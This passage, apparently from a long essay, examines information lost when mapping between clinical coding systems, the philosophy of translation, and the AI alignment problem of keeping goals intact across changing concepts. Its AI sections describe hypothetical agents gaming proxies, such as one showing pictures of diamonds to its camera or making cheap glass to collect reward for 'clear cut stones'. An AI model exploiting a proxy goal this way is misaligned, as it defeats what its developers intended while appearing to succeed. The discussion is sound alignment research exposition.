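In ICD-10-CM, for example, Q82.8 covers "Other specified congenital malformations of skin". AutoICD API, an online copy of the classification, lists harmless skin tags under this code, along with Hailey-Hailey disease, which causes painful blisters, cutis laxa, in which the skin hangs loose, and Darier disease, another rare inherited condition. If next year's edition gave Darier disease its own code, fewer patients would be recorded under Q82.8, and a researcher comparing the two years could mistake this for a fall in the other conditions.

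Under this formula, "other" in one vocabulary matches "other" in another only if the broad categories are the same and the named categories together cover the same cases. Mappers can rarely check this, so they have to adopt a convention. The two ICD-11 studies by Fung and colleagues adopted opposite conventions, which explains part of the gap between their results.

Doctors can also make a diagnosis by exclusion. Before the discovery of the hepatitis C virus in 1989, a patient with viral hepatitis who tested negative for types A and B had "non-A-non-B hepatitis". Cimino uses this diagnosis to explain a second requirement, concept permanence, which allows a concept's name to change but not its meaning. Editors could safely rename "pacemaker" as "implantable pacemaker" when another kind appeared. They could not rename non-A-non-B hepatitis as hepatitis C, because a patient diagnosed in 1980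 did not necessarily have that virus. An "other" category cannot satisfy this requirement, because its meaning depends on which other categories exist.

A leftover category is more stable when it records a fact about the patient, not only that no other category fits. Orphanet, an inventory of rare diseases, has a code for a rare disorder "without a determined diagnosis after full investigation" (Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues, 2026, *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition*). The code will cover fewer patients as tests improve, but it will still mean that doctors investigated fully and found no diagnosis.

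### Distinctions that the target lacks

Rare diseases show that a mapping can have high coverage and still lose a lot of information. Orphanet lists 6,527 rare disorders and has mapped them to the main vocabularies, grading each match.

| Target | Disorders with at least one code | Disorders with an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 97.4% | 6.4% |
| ICD-11 | 71.8% | 14.7% |
| SNOMED CT | 94.8% | 94.8% |

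Nearly every rare disease has an ICD-10 code, but usually shares it with other conditions. FLOTCH syndrome is an inherited condition that whitens the nails and causes cysts on the scalp. *The interoperability between the Spanish version of the International Classification of Diseases* maps it to L60.8, "Other disorders of nails", which leaves out the cysts and the inheritance.

Sharing a code with another condition does the most harm when that condition is common. Orphanet maps Leiner's disease, a rare skin disease of infants, to L21.1, the code for infantile seborrhoeic dermatitis. Many healthy newborns have that rash, so a search for L21.1 would mostly return them. *Enhanced rare disease mapping for phenome-wide genetic association in the UK Biobank* therefore excludes this code from its map. It links an ICD-10 code to a rare disease only if the disease is no more specific than the code,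 which misses some patients but makes the remaining matches more reliable.

Sometimes an intermediate vocabulary removes a distinction that the final vocabulary has. Philofsky, Mullen and colleagues, in *Maximizing EHR Semantic Meaning for Rare Diseases Utilizing a Direct Mapping Strategy*, compared two ways of mapping the terms that American doctors pick on screen to SNOMED CT, one direct and one through ICD-10-CM. The two routes led to the same concept for only 43% of 2,100 rare-disease terms, compared with 68% of the 200 most common diagnoses. Reviewers who did not know which route had produced which answer preferred the direct one for 1,107 (92%) of the 1,200 rare terms on which the routes differed.

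Mesocardia, in which the heart lies in the middle of the chest, and Shone syndrome, a set of obstructions on the left side of the heart, share the ICD-10-CM code Q24.8. Both became "Congenital heart disease" when translated through ICD-10-CM, while direct translation kept them distinct. A hospital that stored the doctor's original term can still recover the difference.

Neither route worked for a few terms. One route mapped "glomus tumor" to haemangioma and the other mapped it to neuroendocrine neoplasm, but the reviewers accepted neither. Doctors have used the name for two different growths, so the mapper would need to know which one the doctor meant.

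Vocabularies also often lack concepts at the edges of their subject. *Assessing the Terminological Representation of Context Factors in Clinical Decision-Making* found that SNOMED CT had no adequate concept for 19% of the factors. The researchers warn that partial matches may be too loose for decision software, especially for social factors and those concerning institutions and colleagues.

### Facts that the target demands

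Translating into a more detailed vocabulary can cause as much trouble as translating into a less detailed one. ICD-11 divides stage 3 chronic kidney disease into 3a and 3b, according to how well the kidneys filter the blood. If a doctor wrote only "stage 3", the coder must either guess between the two or record the disease without a stage.

Stausberg and Vogel (2024), in *Coding Diagnoses from the Electronic Death Certificate with the 11th Revision*, found eight entries like this when they tested ICD-11 on 200 German death certificates. Stausberg, in consultation with Vogel, coded the 433 different diagnosis texts on the certificates, and 430 received at least one code. They judged that the codes adequately represented 362 of the 433 texts (83.6%).

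The codes were often residual, however, and more often than the ICD-10 codes already entered on the same certificates.

| Type of category | ICD-11 stem codes | ICD-10 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | 45.7% | 31.3% |
| Other | 10.9% | 4.6% |

A rise in "unspecified" is expected when a classification requires more detail and doctors keep writing what they always wrote. The rise affected 191 of the 200 certificates. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the figures come from one local health authority and essentially one coder, and the researchers chose 31 of the certificates because they contained a particular kind of wording. The two columns also have different bases, since the ICD-11 column counts each distinct text once and the ICD-10 column counts every entry on the certificates.

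Software can prompt the physician for the missing fact, as SNOMED International's *Mapping SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM Technical Specifications* (2025) describes. This helps with new records but not old ones, because the doctor may have retired and the patient may have died.

### Can combining codes express anything?

Postcoordination may not remove the need for ready-made categories, even if a vocabulary has enough building blocks for a coder to assemble any meaning. Combining codes raised match rates a great deal in both the Korean cancer study and the 2023 test of ICD-11, but those studies tested whether a combination could express a term, and a usable record needs more than that.

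Translation into ICD-11 can require facts that the original text doesn't contain. For 83 of the 433 German texts, ICD-11 required a further code for the cause of the recorded condition, but 77 of the 83 didn't give that cause. These 77 texts appeared in 212 entries. In 117 of those entries, another line of the same certificate named a possible cause, so software that read the whole certificate could have filled at most about half of the gaps. ICD-11 also offered codes for optional detail for 343 texts, but the coder could use all the codes offered for only 15 of them.

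Extra codes do not help when the target system's codes are more specific than the source term, as with rhabdomyolysis. ICD-11 has one code for alcoholic hepatitis with cirrhosis and another for alcoholic cirrhosis without hepatitis. A certificate that lists only "alcoholic cirrhosis of liver" fits neither code, because it does not record whether the patient also had hepatitis. The older ICD-10 has a code for exactly that term, K70.3. ICD-10 represented 18 of the 90 entries that ICD-11 could not represent adequately.

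The vocabulary's rules limit what coders may combine. Coders cannot add a patient's position to an imaging procedure under SNOMED CT's rules, so the Korean cancer study lost that detail. Jang and colleagues suggest that countries add such details in national extensions, or record them with other standards built for imaging and radiotherapy.

Finally, the database has to store the combination, and OMOP splits it into separate records. Gold, Zhang and colleagues report in *ICD10–SNOMED mapping pitfalls* that about 23% of ICD-10-CM codes become two records in this way. For example, E11.10, "Type 2 diabetes mellitus with ketoacidosis without coma", becomes "Type 2 diabetes mellitus" and "Diabetic ketoacidosis without coma". A concept set containing both concepts finds patients with either one. In the three examples that Gold and colleagues tested, this found about four times as many patients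 as a search for both.

The code B37.2, a yeast infection of the skin and nails, becomes two unconnected records, "Candidiasis" and "Disorder of integument". Even a search for both can wrongly match a patient who has a yeast infection of the mouth and an unrelated rash.

### Vague terms

Some source terms are too vague to translate. Jang and colleagues left "oozing", "prolapse", "malfunction" and "for admission" unmapped, even though SNOMED CT has concepts for many kinds of bleeding and prolapse. A nurse reading the chart at the time would have known what was oozing or which organ had prolapsed, but the terms alone do not specify this.

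*SAPPIRE*, a tool for assessing the risk of pressure ulcers, gave a similar result. SNOMED CT had exact matches for 107 of the 112 answers nurses could choose. The three with no match in any vocabulary were "ruddy", "even tone" and "not assessed". The first two are impressions of the skin that depend on the patient's usual colour, and the third describes the nurse's work, not the patient.

A vague term is different from a general one. Cimino points out that "Myocardial infarction" covers several kinds of heart attack but still has a single meaning, a particular process in a particular place. "Diabetes" on its own is vague because it could mean diabetes mellitus or diabetes insipidus, which are separate diseases. A mapper can match a general term to an equally general target without losing anything, but a vague term has no correct target until someone supplies the context.

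### Things that exist in one country only

RxNorm, the American vocabulary for medicines, had no code for 1.2% of the Korean cancer centre's medicines, including TS-1, a cancer drug approved only in some countries. This is the easiest of the lasting failures to repair, because everyone agrees on what the drug is and it only needs a code. Reich and colleagues describe how OHDSI built an extension to RxNorm for products sold outside the United States.

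Translation is harder when national law defines the category. A disease is rare in Japan if it affects fewer than 1 person in 2,500, and in Europe if it affects no more than 1 in 2,000. The American limit is 200,000 patients, or about 1 in 1,700 for a population of 340 million. A disease that affects 1 person in 1,800 would be rare in the United States but not in Europe or Japan. Orphanet uses the European limit and, when a disease turns out to be too common, withdraws its code without naming a replacement. Adding a new code would not make "patients with a rare disease" mean the same group in all three places.

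### Categories that overlap

When two categories only partly overlap, mapping one to the other leaves out some patients and includes others who don't belong. The Spanish rare-disease team had this problem with ataxia-pancytopenia syndrome, which causes poor coordination and a shortage of blood cells. The syndrome fits both "Other constitutional aplasias", a group of blood disorders, and "Other hereditary ataxias", a group of diseases of the nervous system. The team's rules allowed only one code, and they chose the one for blood disorders, so a search of the hereditary ataxias will miss these patients.

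Faecal impaction, a hard mass of stool stuck in the bowel, is a purer case, and the 2023 ICD-11 study could not translate it cleanly. The American "obstruction" and the international "constipation" both include it, but each also covers many patients who are not covered by the other.

### Labels that match while the criteria differ

Partial overlap between two categories is hardest to notice when they have the same name. Psychiatry's two main sets of diagnostic definitions are the ICD and the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM). Their publishers tried to harmonise the latest editions, ICD-11 and DSM-5, through a joint group. In 2021 First, Gaebel and colleagues compared the requirements for the 103 disorders that appear in both (*An organization- and category-level comparison of diagnostic requirements for mental disorders*). They rated 31 (30.1%) as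 essentially identical. Another 42 (40.8%) had minor differences in definition, 10 (9.7%) differed slightly because DSM-5 is more specific, and 20 (19.4%) had major differences. ICD-11 also has 19 categories that DSM-5 lacks, and DSM-5 has seven that ICD-11 lacks. First and colleagues still conclude that the two systems are closer than at any time since the editions of the late 1960s. A map based on names would match all 103 disorders without showing how their definitions differ.

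ICD-11 and DSM-5 define post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) differently. ICD-11 requires three core symptoms (reliving the event, avoiding reminders of it and a persistent sense of threat), while DSM-5 uses a longer list. *PTSD or not PTSD?* applied DSM-5 and a draft of the ICD-11 criteria to young survivors of the 2011 attacks in Norway and to their parents. The two diagnoses predicted anxiety, depression and difficulty in daily life about equally well, but there was a "disturbingly low overlap" between the people who received them. A health service that switched definitions could therefore end up treating different people, even if the new diagnosis predicted these problems about as well as the old one.

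Whether ICD-11 or DSM-5 is stricter depends on the disorder. In *Estimated prevalence of gaming disorder based on ICD-11 and DSM-5 frameworks*, de Ternay, Simon and colleagues conclude from a large sample of young Swiss men that ICD-11 has a slightly higher threshold for gaming disorder. According to *Bipolar disorders in ICD-11*, however, ICD-11 generally avoids the symptom counts and minimum durations that DSM-5 sets for episodes of mania, and leaves more to the clinician's judgment. A single correction factor for converting psychiatric diagnoses between the two systems would therefore be wrong for many of them.

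### Maps that go out of date

A map that is correct today can become wrong when either vocabulary changes. *Evaluating the impact of different vocabulary versions on cohort definitions and CDM* (Dymshyts, DeFalco and colleagues) examined how later vocabulary releases had affected the ready-made cohort definitions in OHDSI's public library. Of the 599 definitions, 343 (57%) had at least one change. Among the concepts used, 630 were no longer standard and 114 had moved to a different part of the database. The definitions had also gained 2,665 source codes and lost 854.

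Some of the changes were improvements. The ICD-9-CM code for excessive or frequent menstruation, with nearly 30 million records in the databases the team examined, had mapped only to "Finding of menstrual bleeding". A later release mapped it to a more precise concept, and the definition of heavy menstrual bleeding began to include patients it had wrongly left out.

Other changes can make a definition miss patients. "Weakness", with 167 million records, moved from the conditions table to the observations table, so a definition that uses it as a sign of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, now misses those records.

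Dymshyts and colleagues did not run the definitions on patient data, so the 57% counts every definition whose contents changed, whether or not its cohort changed noticeably. They also had to infer each definition's starting release from dates. Researchers who freeze the vocabulary avoid these changes but keep the old errors. The practical choice is to recheck definitions at every release, as the team recommends.

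### Is any failure one of principle?

Adding codes would fix the missing drug, and better records would fix the missing kidney stage. But every map that uses only the source code must give two patients with the same code the same target. If the target vocabulary separates those patients, as ICD-11 separates stages 3a and 3b, the map must either misplace one of them or leave the choice open for both.

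This limit applies to tables, since a doctor could still measure the patient's kidney function. Three twentieth-century philosophers considered the harder possibility that translation could fail even when everyone has all the facts.

### Kuhn on rival taxonomies

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn spent his later years studying how scientific vocabularies change when theories do. In "The Road since Structure" (1991), he argued that the kinds named in a scientific vocabulary cannot overlap unless one contains the other. For example, all dogs are mammals, but no dog is also a cat. He reasoned that the name of a kind carries expectations about how its members behave, so something that belonged to two rival kinds would be subject to conflicting expectations.

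Kuhn's example was the word "planet". Ptolemaic astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth, while Copernicans counted the Earth but not the Sun or the Moon. Both counted Mars. The two categories overlap and neither contains the other, so no single vocabulary can hold both, and the Copernican sentence "planets travel around the Sun" cannot be translated into the Ptolemaic vocabulary. Kuhn thought a historian could still understand the older astronomers by learning their vocabulary as a second language, without being able to translate it into the first.

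Faecal impaction falls in both bowel categories, just as Mars is a planet in both the Ptolemaic and Copernican systems. A coder who knows both classifications can code the same patient correctly in each, as in dual coding, but nobody can write a line in a map that converts one category into the other. Kuhn also held that people learn the names of kinds in groups, by contrast with one another, so changing one affects its neighbours. This applies most strongly to residual categories such as "Other", which are defined only by contrast.

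In medicine, though, analysts can usually work around the overlap. They can divide the two bowel categories into impaction, other obstructions, and constipation without impaction. Combining impaction with either of the other two groups gives back one of the original categories. The same method works for any two classifications if the records contain enough detail to sort the patients. Kuhn could reply that this creates a third vocabulary and does not explain why each group of astronomers or doctors drew the line where they did. That is a serious point about theories, but someone counting patients mostly needs the right members in each group.

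SNOMED CT also routinely lets categories overlap, so pneumonia, for example, is both an infection and a lung disease. The rule against overlap applies to classifications that must put each case in one place, and Kuhn's account explains the most about converting between those.

### Quine on rival translations

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine described a translation problem that does not depend on any difference between the two vocabularies. He imagined a linguist with no dictionary or interpreter who hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing does not help, because pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but a different translation of "same" can make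 the answer fit the other meanings.

Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers say, or would say in any situation, and still disagree with each other. He thought more evidence could not settle the disagreement, because there is no further fact to discover. Noam Chomsky objected that several theories can fit the same data in any science, so this gives no special reason to doubt that meanings are real.

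Most disagreements between maps are easier to resolve than this. When OHDSI and SNOMED International chose different targets for "Zoster encephalitis", a medical dictionary was enough to show which was wrong. A doctor can also explain to the mapper, in a language they share, what a term meant.

*Terminology binding with SNOMED CT to bridge differences in information structures* describes a closer case, in which the researchers could not convert between the values "Cannot be determined" and "Indeterminate". They suggest that the first refers more to the process of examination and the second to its result, but also that one of the two concepts could be retired. If doctors use both in exactly the same circumstances, no review of their charts will show which meaning they intended, and the editors can only make a ruling. Quine's argument explains why a few choices between near-synonyms have no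 correct answer, but it does not explain the large losses, where a correct answer exists but the record no longer contains it.

### Davidson on shared belief

Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that the idea of a complete failure of translation makes no sense. To treat someone's noises as speech, a listener has to suppose that the speaker has beliefs and means something by the words. The listener cannot discover the beliefs without knowing the meanings, or the meanings without knowing the beliefs. The listener therefore has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, by the listener's own standards, and work out the meanings from there. If this never produced a translation, the listener would have no evidence of a different way of thinking, and no reason to call the noises a language.

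Translation can partly fail, but people can recognise a partial failure only against a background of agreement. Even then, they may not know what kind of failure it is. In Davidson's example, a companion sees a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each. The companion may have misjudged the mast's position or may use the word "yawl" differently, and one remark is not enough to tell which.

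The Calgary field test of ICD-11 had this difficulty on a large scale, since a mismatch could come from the two classifications or from the coders. The researchers did not know how often coders disagreed when using the older classification alone. Davidson's argument explains why they needed that figure, since people can measure a difference in meaning only after establishing how far speakers agree when they use the same words.

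It also explains why experts can describe the clinical failures so precisely. They can state the difference between "stage 3" and "stage 3a" because both rest on the same measurement of kidney function. First and colleagues could grade 103 psychiatric disorders by how much the definitions differed because the two manuals' descriptions mostly match.

Davidson used the same point against Kuhn, noting that Kuhn explained supposedly untranslatable theories in ordinary modern English. Kuhn replied in "Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability" (1983) that such explanations teach the reader the old terms rather than translate them. The dispute matters little for medical records, because on either account a person who knows both vocabularies can say how they differ. Information is lost when a mapping table replaces that person and the original record is no longer available.

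## What happens to a goal when an AI system has different concepts?

People state goals in terms of categories, so a goal's meaning can change when the system pursuing it divides the world into different categories. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, call this the ontology identification problem, where "ontology" means a concept scheme. The system learns its own categories, and they may change while it is running.

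### The diamond maximizer

The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started. It describes an agent (a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal) whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal is deliberately simple: the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, so defining it doesn't require settling a question about human values.

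Programmers could still fail for either of two reasons. They might be wrong about what diamond is made of, if physics has a deeper level than they know. Or they might know exactly what diamond is but be unable to find it in the agent's model of the world, which has no labels that a person can read.

Finding the concepts that a goal refers to is hardest in AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its sensory input and favours those that predict it well. If the goal is to make diamonds, the agent needs a way to identify carbon, but a program can predict perfectly without containing anything that a person would recognise as carbon. The programmers could instead reward the agent for camera images of diamonds, but then it could succeed by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

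Suppose the programmers get around this by allowing only hypotheses in which the universe consists of the indivisible atoms of physics around 1900. They can now count carbon atoms directly. However, real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, so no allowed hypothesis describes the real universe. Arbital's page argues that the simplest one to fit the evidence would be a universe of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamond in the imagined universe outside the computer, and its behavior in our universe would be hard to predict.

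A person who wanted diamonds and then learned about nuclei would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and would still want diamonds. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and describes it as an open problem with no candidate formula.

Translating a goal into new concepts can also require a decision that the old goal does not contain. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier because it has two more neutrons. A goal about carbon written before the discovery of neutrons does not determine whether carbon-14 counts. A further test can show whether a patient with stage 3 kidney disease is in stage 3a or 3b, but no further test on the carbon would answer this question. Arbital compares the question to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which depends on what people care about even when all the facts about chimpanzee brains are known.

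The agent could ask its programmers about such cases. But its goal would then have to include a definition of "programmer", which could fail in the same way as the definition of "carbon".

An agent might replace its categories long before it discovers new physics, simply because it has found a more efficient way to represent the same things. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), also separates changes in a model's level of detail from changes in context. A pointing finger is neutral in some cultures and insulting in others, and a more detailed model of the finger would not help an agent tell which. Pärnpuu observed that the problem had little practical importance at the time because programmers could adjust a system's model by hand. Manual adjustment works less well for systems whose categories come from training.

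### A corridor with an extra location

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) is an early formal treatment of the problem. An agent faces an "ontological crisis" when it replaces its model of the world and its goal refers to things in the old one. De Blanc rejects defining the goal entirely in terms of sensory input, which does not change with the model, because that input is only a proxy for the outcome people want and the agent might manipulate it.

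De Blanc's alternative is to build a map from the new model to the old one. For each state *s* of the new model, the map φ gives the probability of each state *t* of the old model. If U is the utility function, which scores how desirable each old state is, a new state gets the average score of the old states it maps to:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t|s) × U(t)

De Blanc looks for a map that preserves how the models behave, since labels can't be relied on. A good pair of maps, one in each direction, should let either model simulate the other. If someone translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should be close to the new model's own prediction. The predicted sensor readings should match too. A program adjusts both maps to minimize the mismatch.

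De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best map in ten runs was roughly this:

| Location in the new model | Location in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
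| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The goal is preserved, since only the new right end scores 1. The result would be less clear if the agent had wanted to stand at old location 3. New location 4 would then score 1 and new location 3 about 0.5, and neither model contains the information needed to decide whether the programmers meant the middle of the longer corridor.

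De Blanc notes that converting from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true for the ends of the five-location corridor, but the middle location has only a 28% chance of being mapped back to itself. The ends translate well because the agent can see them and both models connect them to the same observations.

De Blanc acknowledges that the method works only for models with a finite list of states and identical sensors and actions, and that it requires too much computation when the models are large. The program also produced different maps from different starting points.

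### When a concept is certain to carry over

John Wentworth and David Lorell have a more general result that is also based on shared observations. Wentworth regards alignment as mainly a problem of translation. A very capable system might predict the world using a model far more detailed than any person's, and the things people want, such as healthy trees, would have to be connected to that model. The system could do the translating itself, but "translate what people mean" is another human idea that it would first have to interpret correctly.

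Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent's concept is guaranteed to be expressible in terms of another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The models may explain those predictions with completely different latents, which are variables that nobody observes directly. Alice's latent is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

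- **Mediation.** The latent accounts for everything that the two parts have in common. To someone who knows its value, one part gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out the latent's value.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container nearly meets both conditions. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading in any region, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about how molecules move in one region by observing those in a distant region.

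Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out Alice's, as long as Bob's meets the mediation condition. This is because Bob's latent must contain all the information the two parts share, including Alice's latent, which can be worked out from either part. Conversely, a concept that is recoverable from every such latent Bob could choose must also be recoverable from each part alone, because Bob could use either part, X₁ or X₂, as his latent.

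The theorem tolerates small errors, measured by conditional entropy, which also measures the source detail lost in a clinical map. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The same side usually wins both batches, so redundancy nearly holds, with an error of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, an agent whose model contains only the coin's bias can name the winner with an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

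The guarantee has demanding assumptions. The agents must make the same predictions about the two parts and agree on how to divide the world into them. Bob's latents must also explain the whole connection between the two parts. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. The theorem also establishes only that a translation exists, so the agents still have to find out which of Bob's variables correspond to Alice's word.

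By this standard, a residual category such as "other specified" is a poor candidate for translation, because you can't tell from observing the patient which conditions are on the rest of the list. The same problem applies to a category that depends on a legal threshold, such as "rare disease".

### How far the theory has got

The mathematics of natural latents is still developing. Some natural latents are random, while others are exact functions of the observations and are easier to work with. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that any approximate random latent can be replaced by an exact function, with an error larger by at most a constant factor. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report finding a fatal flaw in the proof.

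About a year later Lorell produced a new proof with the help of language models, and a computer has checked it. The first version allowed the error to grow by a factor of 1,771, and later versions have reduced this to 96. With a factor of 96, an error of 0.01 bits could still become almost one bit, which is all the information in a yes-or-no distinction. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2.

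Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* reports that the pair's main focus has moved on from natural latents. Their long-term plan is to search an AI system's internal concepts for a suitable goal and direct the system's own planning ability towards it. The theory of natural latents describes what information has to pass between parts of a system, but not how a neural network will represent that information or what laws relate high-level variables to each other.

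The plan depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different kinds of mind will converge on the same useful summaries of the world. As evidence, Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, neural networks contain features people can recognise, and engineers have successfully merged separately trained networks. They also argue that a system with limited capacity should tend to use natural latents because these are the smallest summaries that suffice.

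*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis, arguing that systems need not converge on the same concepts. The evidence from neural networks is also weaker than it looks, because today's models learn from largely the same human texts and photographs. This could explain why they resemble one another, even if a system with different senses would form different concepts.

A commenter on Wentworth's plan objects that concepts such as love and humour may be natural for humans only because of how human minds work. If so, temperature would translate well, but the concepts people most want an AI system to respect would not. The natural latents theorem does not answer this objection, because it covers only concepts that meet its conditions, and nobody has shown that human values do.

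### Do the same features appear twice?

Researchers often look for a language model's concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the model's internal activity from a long list of features. Only a few features are active at any moment. A feature might respond to a particular word or a grammatical construction. If the features were the model's own categories, training the autoencoder again on the same activity should produce the same list.

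In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. With about 131,000 features on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. They found the same effect in three language models and with several autoencoder designs, though some designs were more stable than others. They conclude that the features are a useful way to break down the model's activity but should not be taken as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

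The result is less discouraging when researchers measure which features fail to reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Each feature is a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had one pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 is identical). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The table compares features that reappeared in at least 95% of runs with those that reappeared in at most 5%.

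| Measure | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| How often the feature is active | 0.44% of positions in the text | 0.18% |
| Descriptions that mention a "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Descriptions that mention a "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |

Unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing a set of stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

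Unstable features from different runs still occupied much the same region of the model's activity, but they divided it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues could reliably recover the region but not the individual divisions within it. A developer who attached a goal to a single unstable feature would therefore be relying on a boundary that would have fallen elsewhere in another training run.

The 30% and 75% figures come from different models, different layers and lists of very different lengths, so they do not show that autoencoders improved between the two studies. Gerasimov and colleagues found almost the same matches when they matched features one to one, as earlier studies usually did, so the matching rule probably explains little of the gap.

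Both studies compare runs on the same model. They do not measure how many features two different models share, or whether a direction that represents a concept in one model would detect the same concept in another. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work that has matched features across different architectures, but a figure for overlap between models would need careful interpretation. If two models shared half their features, the other half could reflect a real difference in concepts or only the disagreement between two autoencoders on the same model. The Calgary field test of ICD-11 had the same difficulty.

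### What a merger costs an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act so as to collect rewards. Its world is described as a set of states, with a choice of actions in each and a probability of moving to each next state. Researchers have proved limits on how much reward an agent can lose by merging states. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) consider an agent that treats several states as one, works out the best plan for this simplified world and then follows that plan in the full one.

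The proof uses the Q-value of an action, which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts perfectly afterwards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is below 1. Suppose the agent merges two states only if their Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. Then, from any starting state,

value lost ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

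Merging shifts every Q-value by at most ε/(1 − γ), because small errors accumulate over future rewards. An agent that picks the action that looks best may be overrating it and underrating a better one, so a single choice loses at most twice as much, 2ε/(1 − γ). The agent can make this mistake at every step, which multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ), giving a total loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

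If ε is 0, the agent loses nothing, much as merging clinical codes doesn't affect a definition that treats them alike. As ε grows, the bound soon exceeds the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), and stops being informative because no agent can lose more than that.

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible total reward | Bound on the loss | Value of ε at which the bound is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 200ε | 0.05 |
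| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000ε | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,000,000ε | 0.0005 |

To keep a guarantee, an agent that plans far ahead can therefore merge only states that are almost interchangeable. This is also difficult to check in advance, because computing the Q-values requires solving the full problem that the merger was meant to avoid. Abel and colleagues also prove a bound for states with similar immediate rewards and similar chances of moving to each next state, which people can compare more easily. That bound is much weaker, at about 1.8 million times ε with 1,000 states and γ at 0.9.

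These are worst cases, and most mergers will cause smaller losses. But a better proof cannot remove the problem altogether. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) gives a related bound on the value an agent can lose in one episode by merging states, and shows that in some environments the loss reaches that bound, up to a constant factor.

The guarantee also applies to only one environment. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) merges states only if every sequence of actions has the same expected outcome from each of them, which seems a strict test. It then constructs a case in which the best plan for the merged states is inferior in a second environment. Even when the best plan transfers, the agent has to recalculate the value of each state.

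The most important assumption is that ε is the largest difference between any two merged states. Clinical measures such as coverage by record and conditional entropy are averages over past records, so a rare exception barely affects them.

### Diamonds and glass

An invented example shows the difference between an average and a worst case. Suppose a jeweller wants diamonds, but the nearest category in their records is "clear cut stone", which covers 9,900 diamonds and 100 pieces of glass.

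This map works very well for searching the records. A search for diamonds returns all 9,900 diamonds plus 100 pieces of glass, an error rate of about 1%. The map loses 0.081 bits of information per record, less than the 0.12 bits of uncertainty in the coin example.

Now the jeweller gives an agent a budget of 1,000 and pays it the same amount for every clear cut stone it produces. A diamond costs 10 to make and a piece of glass costs 1. The agent can produce 100 diamonds or 1,000 pieces of glass, so it makes only glass. The jeweller receives no diamonds, although the category was 99% accurate on the stones in the records.

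Accuracy on past records does not predict the outcome here because the agent chooses what the new records will contain. An analyst who relied on the old proportions would value each stone at 0.99 diamonds and expect the agent's output to be worth 990. The analyst could have seen this risk from the bound for merged states. If a diamond is worth 1 to the jeweller and glass is worth 0, ε is at least as large as the whole difference between success and failure, so the bound gives no guarantee.

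Checking the stones helps less than expected. If an inspector recognises every diamond but also accepts some of the glass, an agent paid only for accepted stones can still earn money from glass.

| Share of glass the inspector accepts | Accepted stones if the agent makes only glass | Accepted stones if it makes only diamonds | What the agent makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | Glass |
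| 50% | 500 | 100 | Glass |
| 11% | 110 | 100 | Glass |
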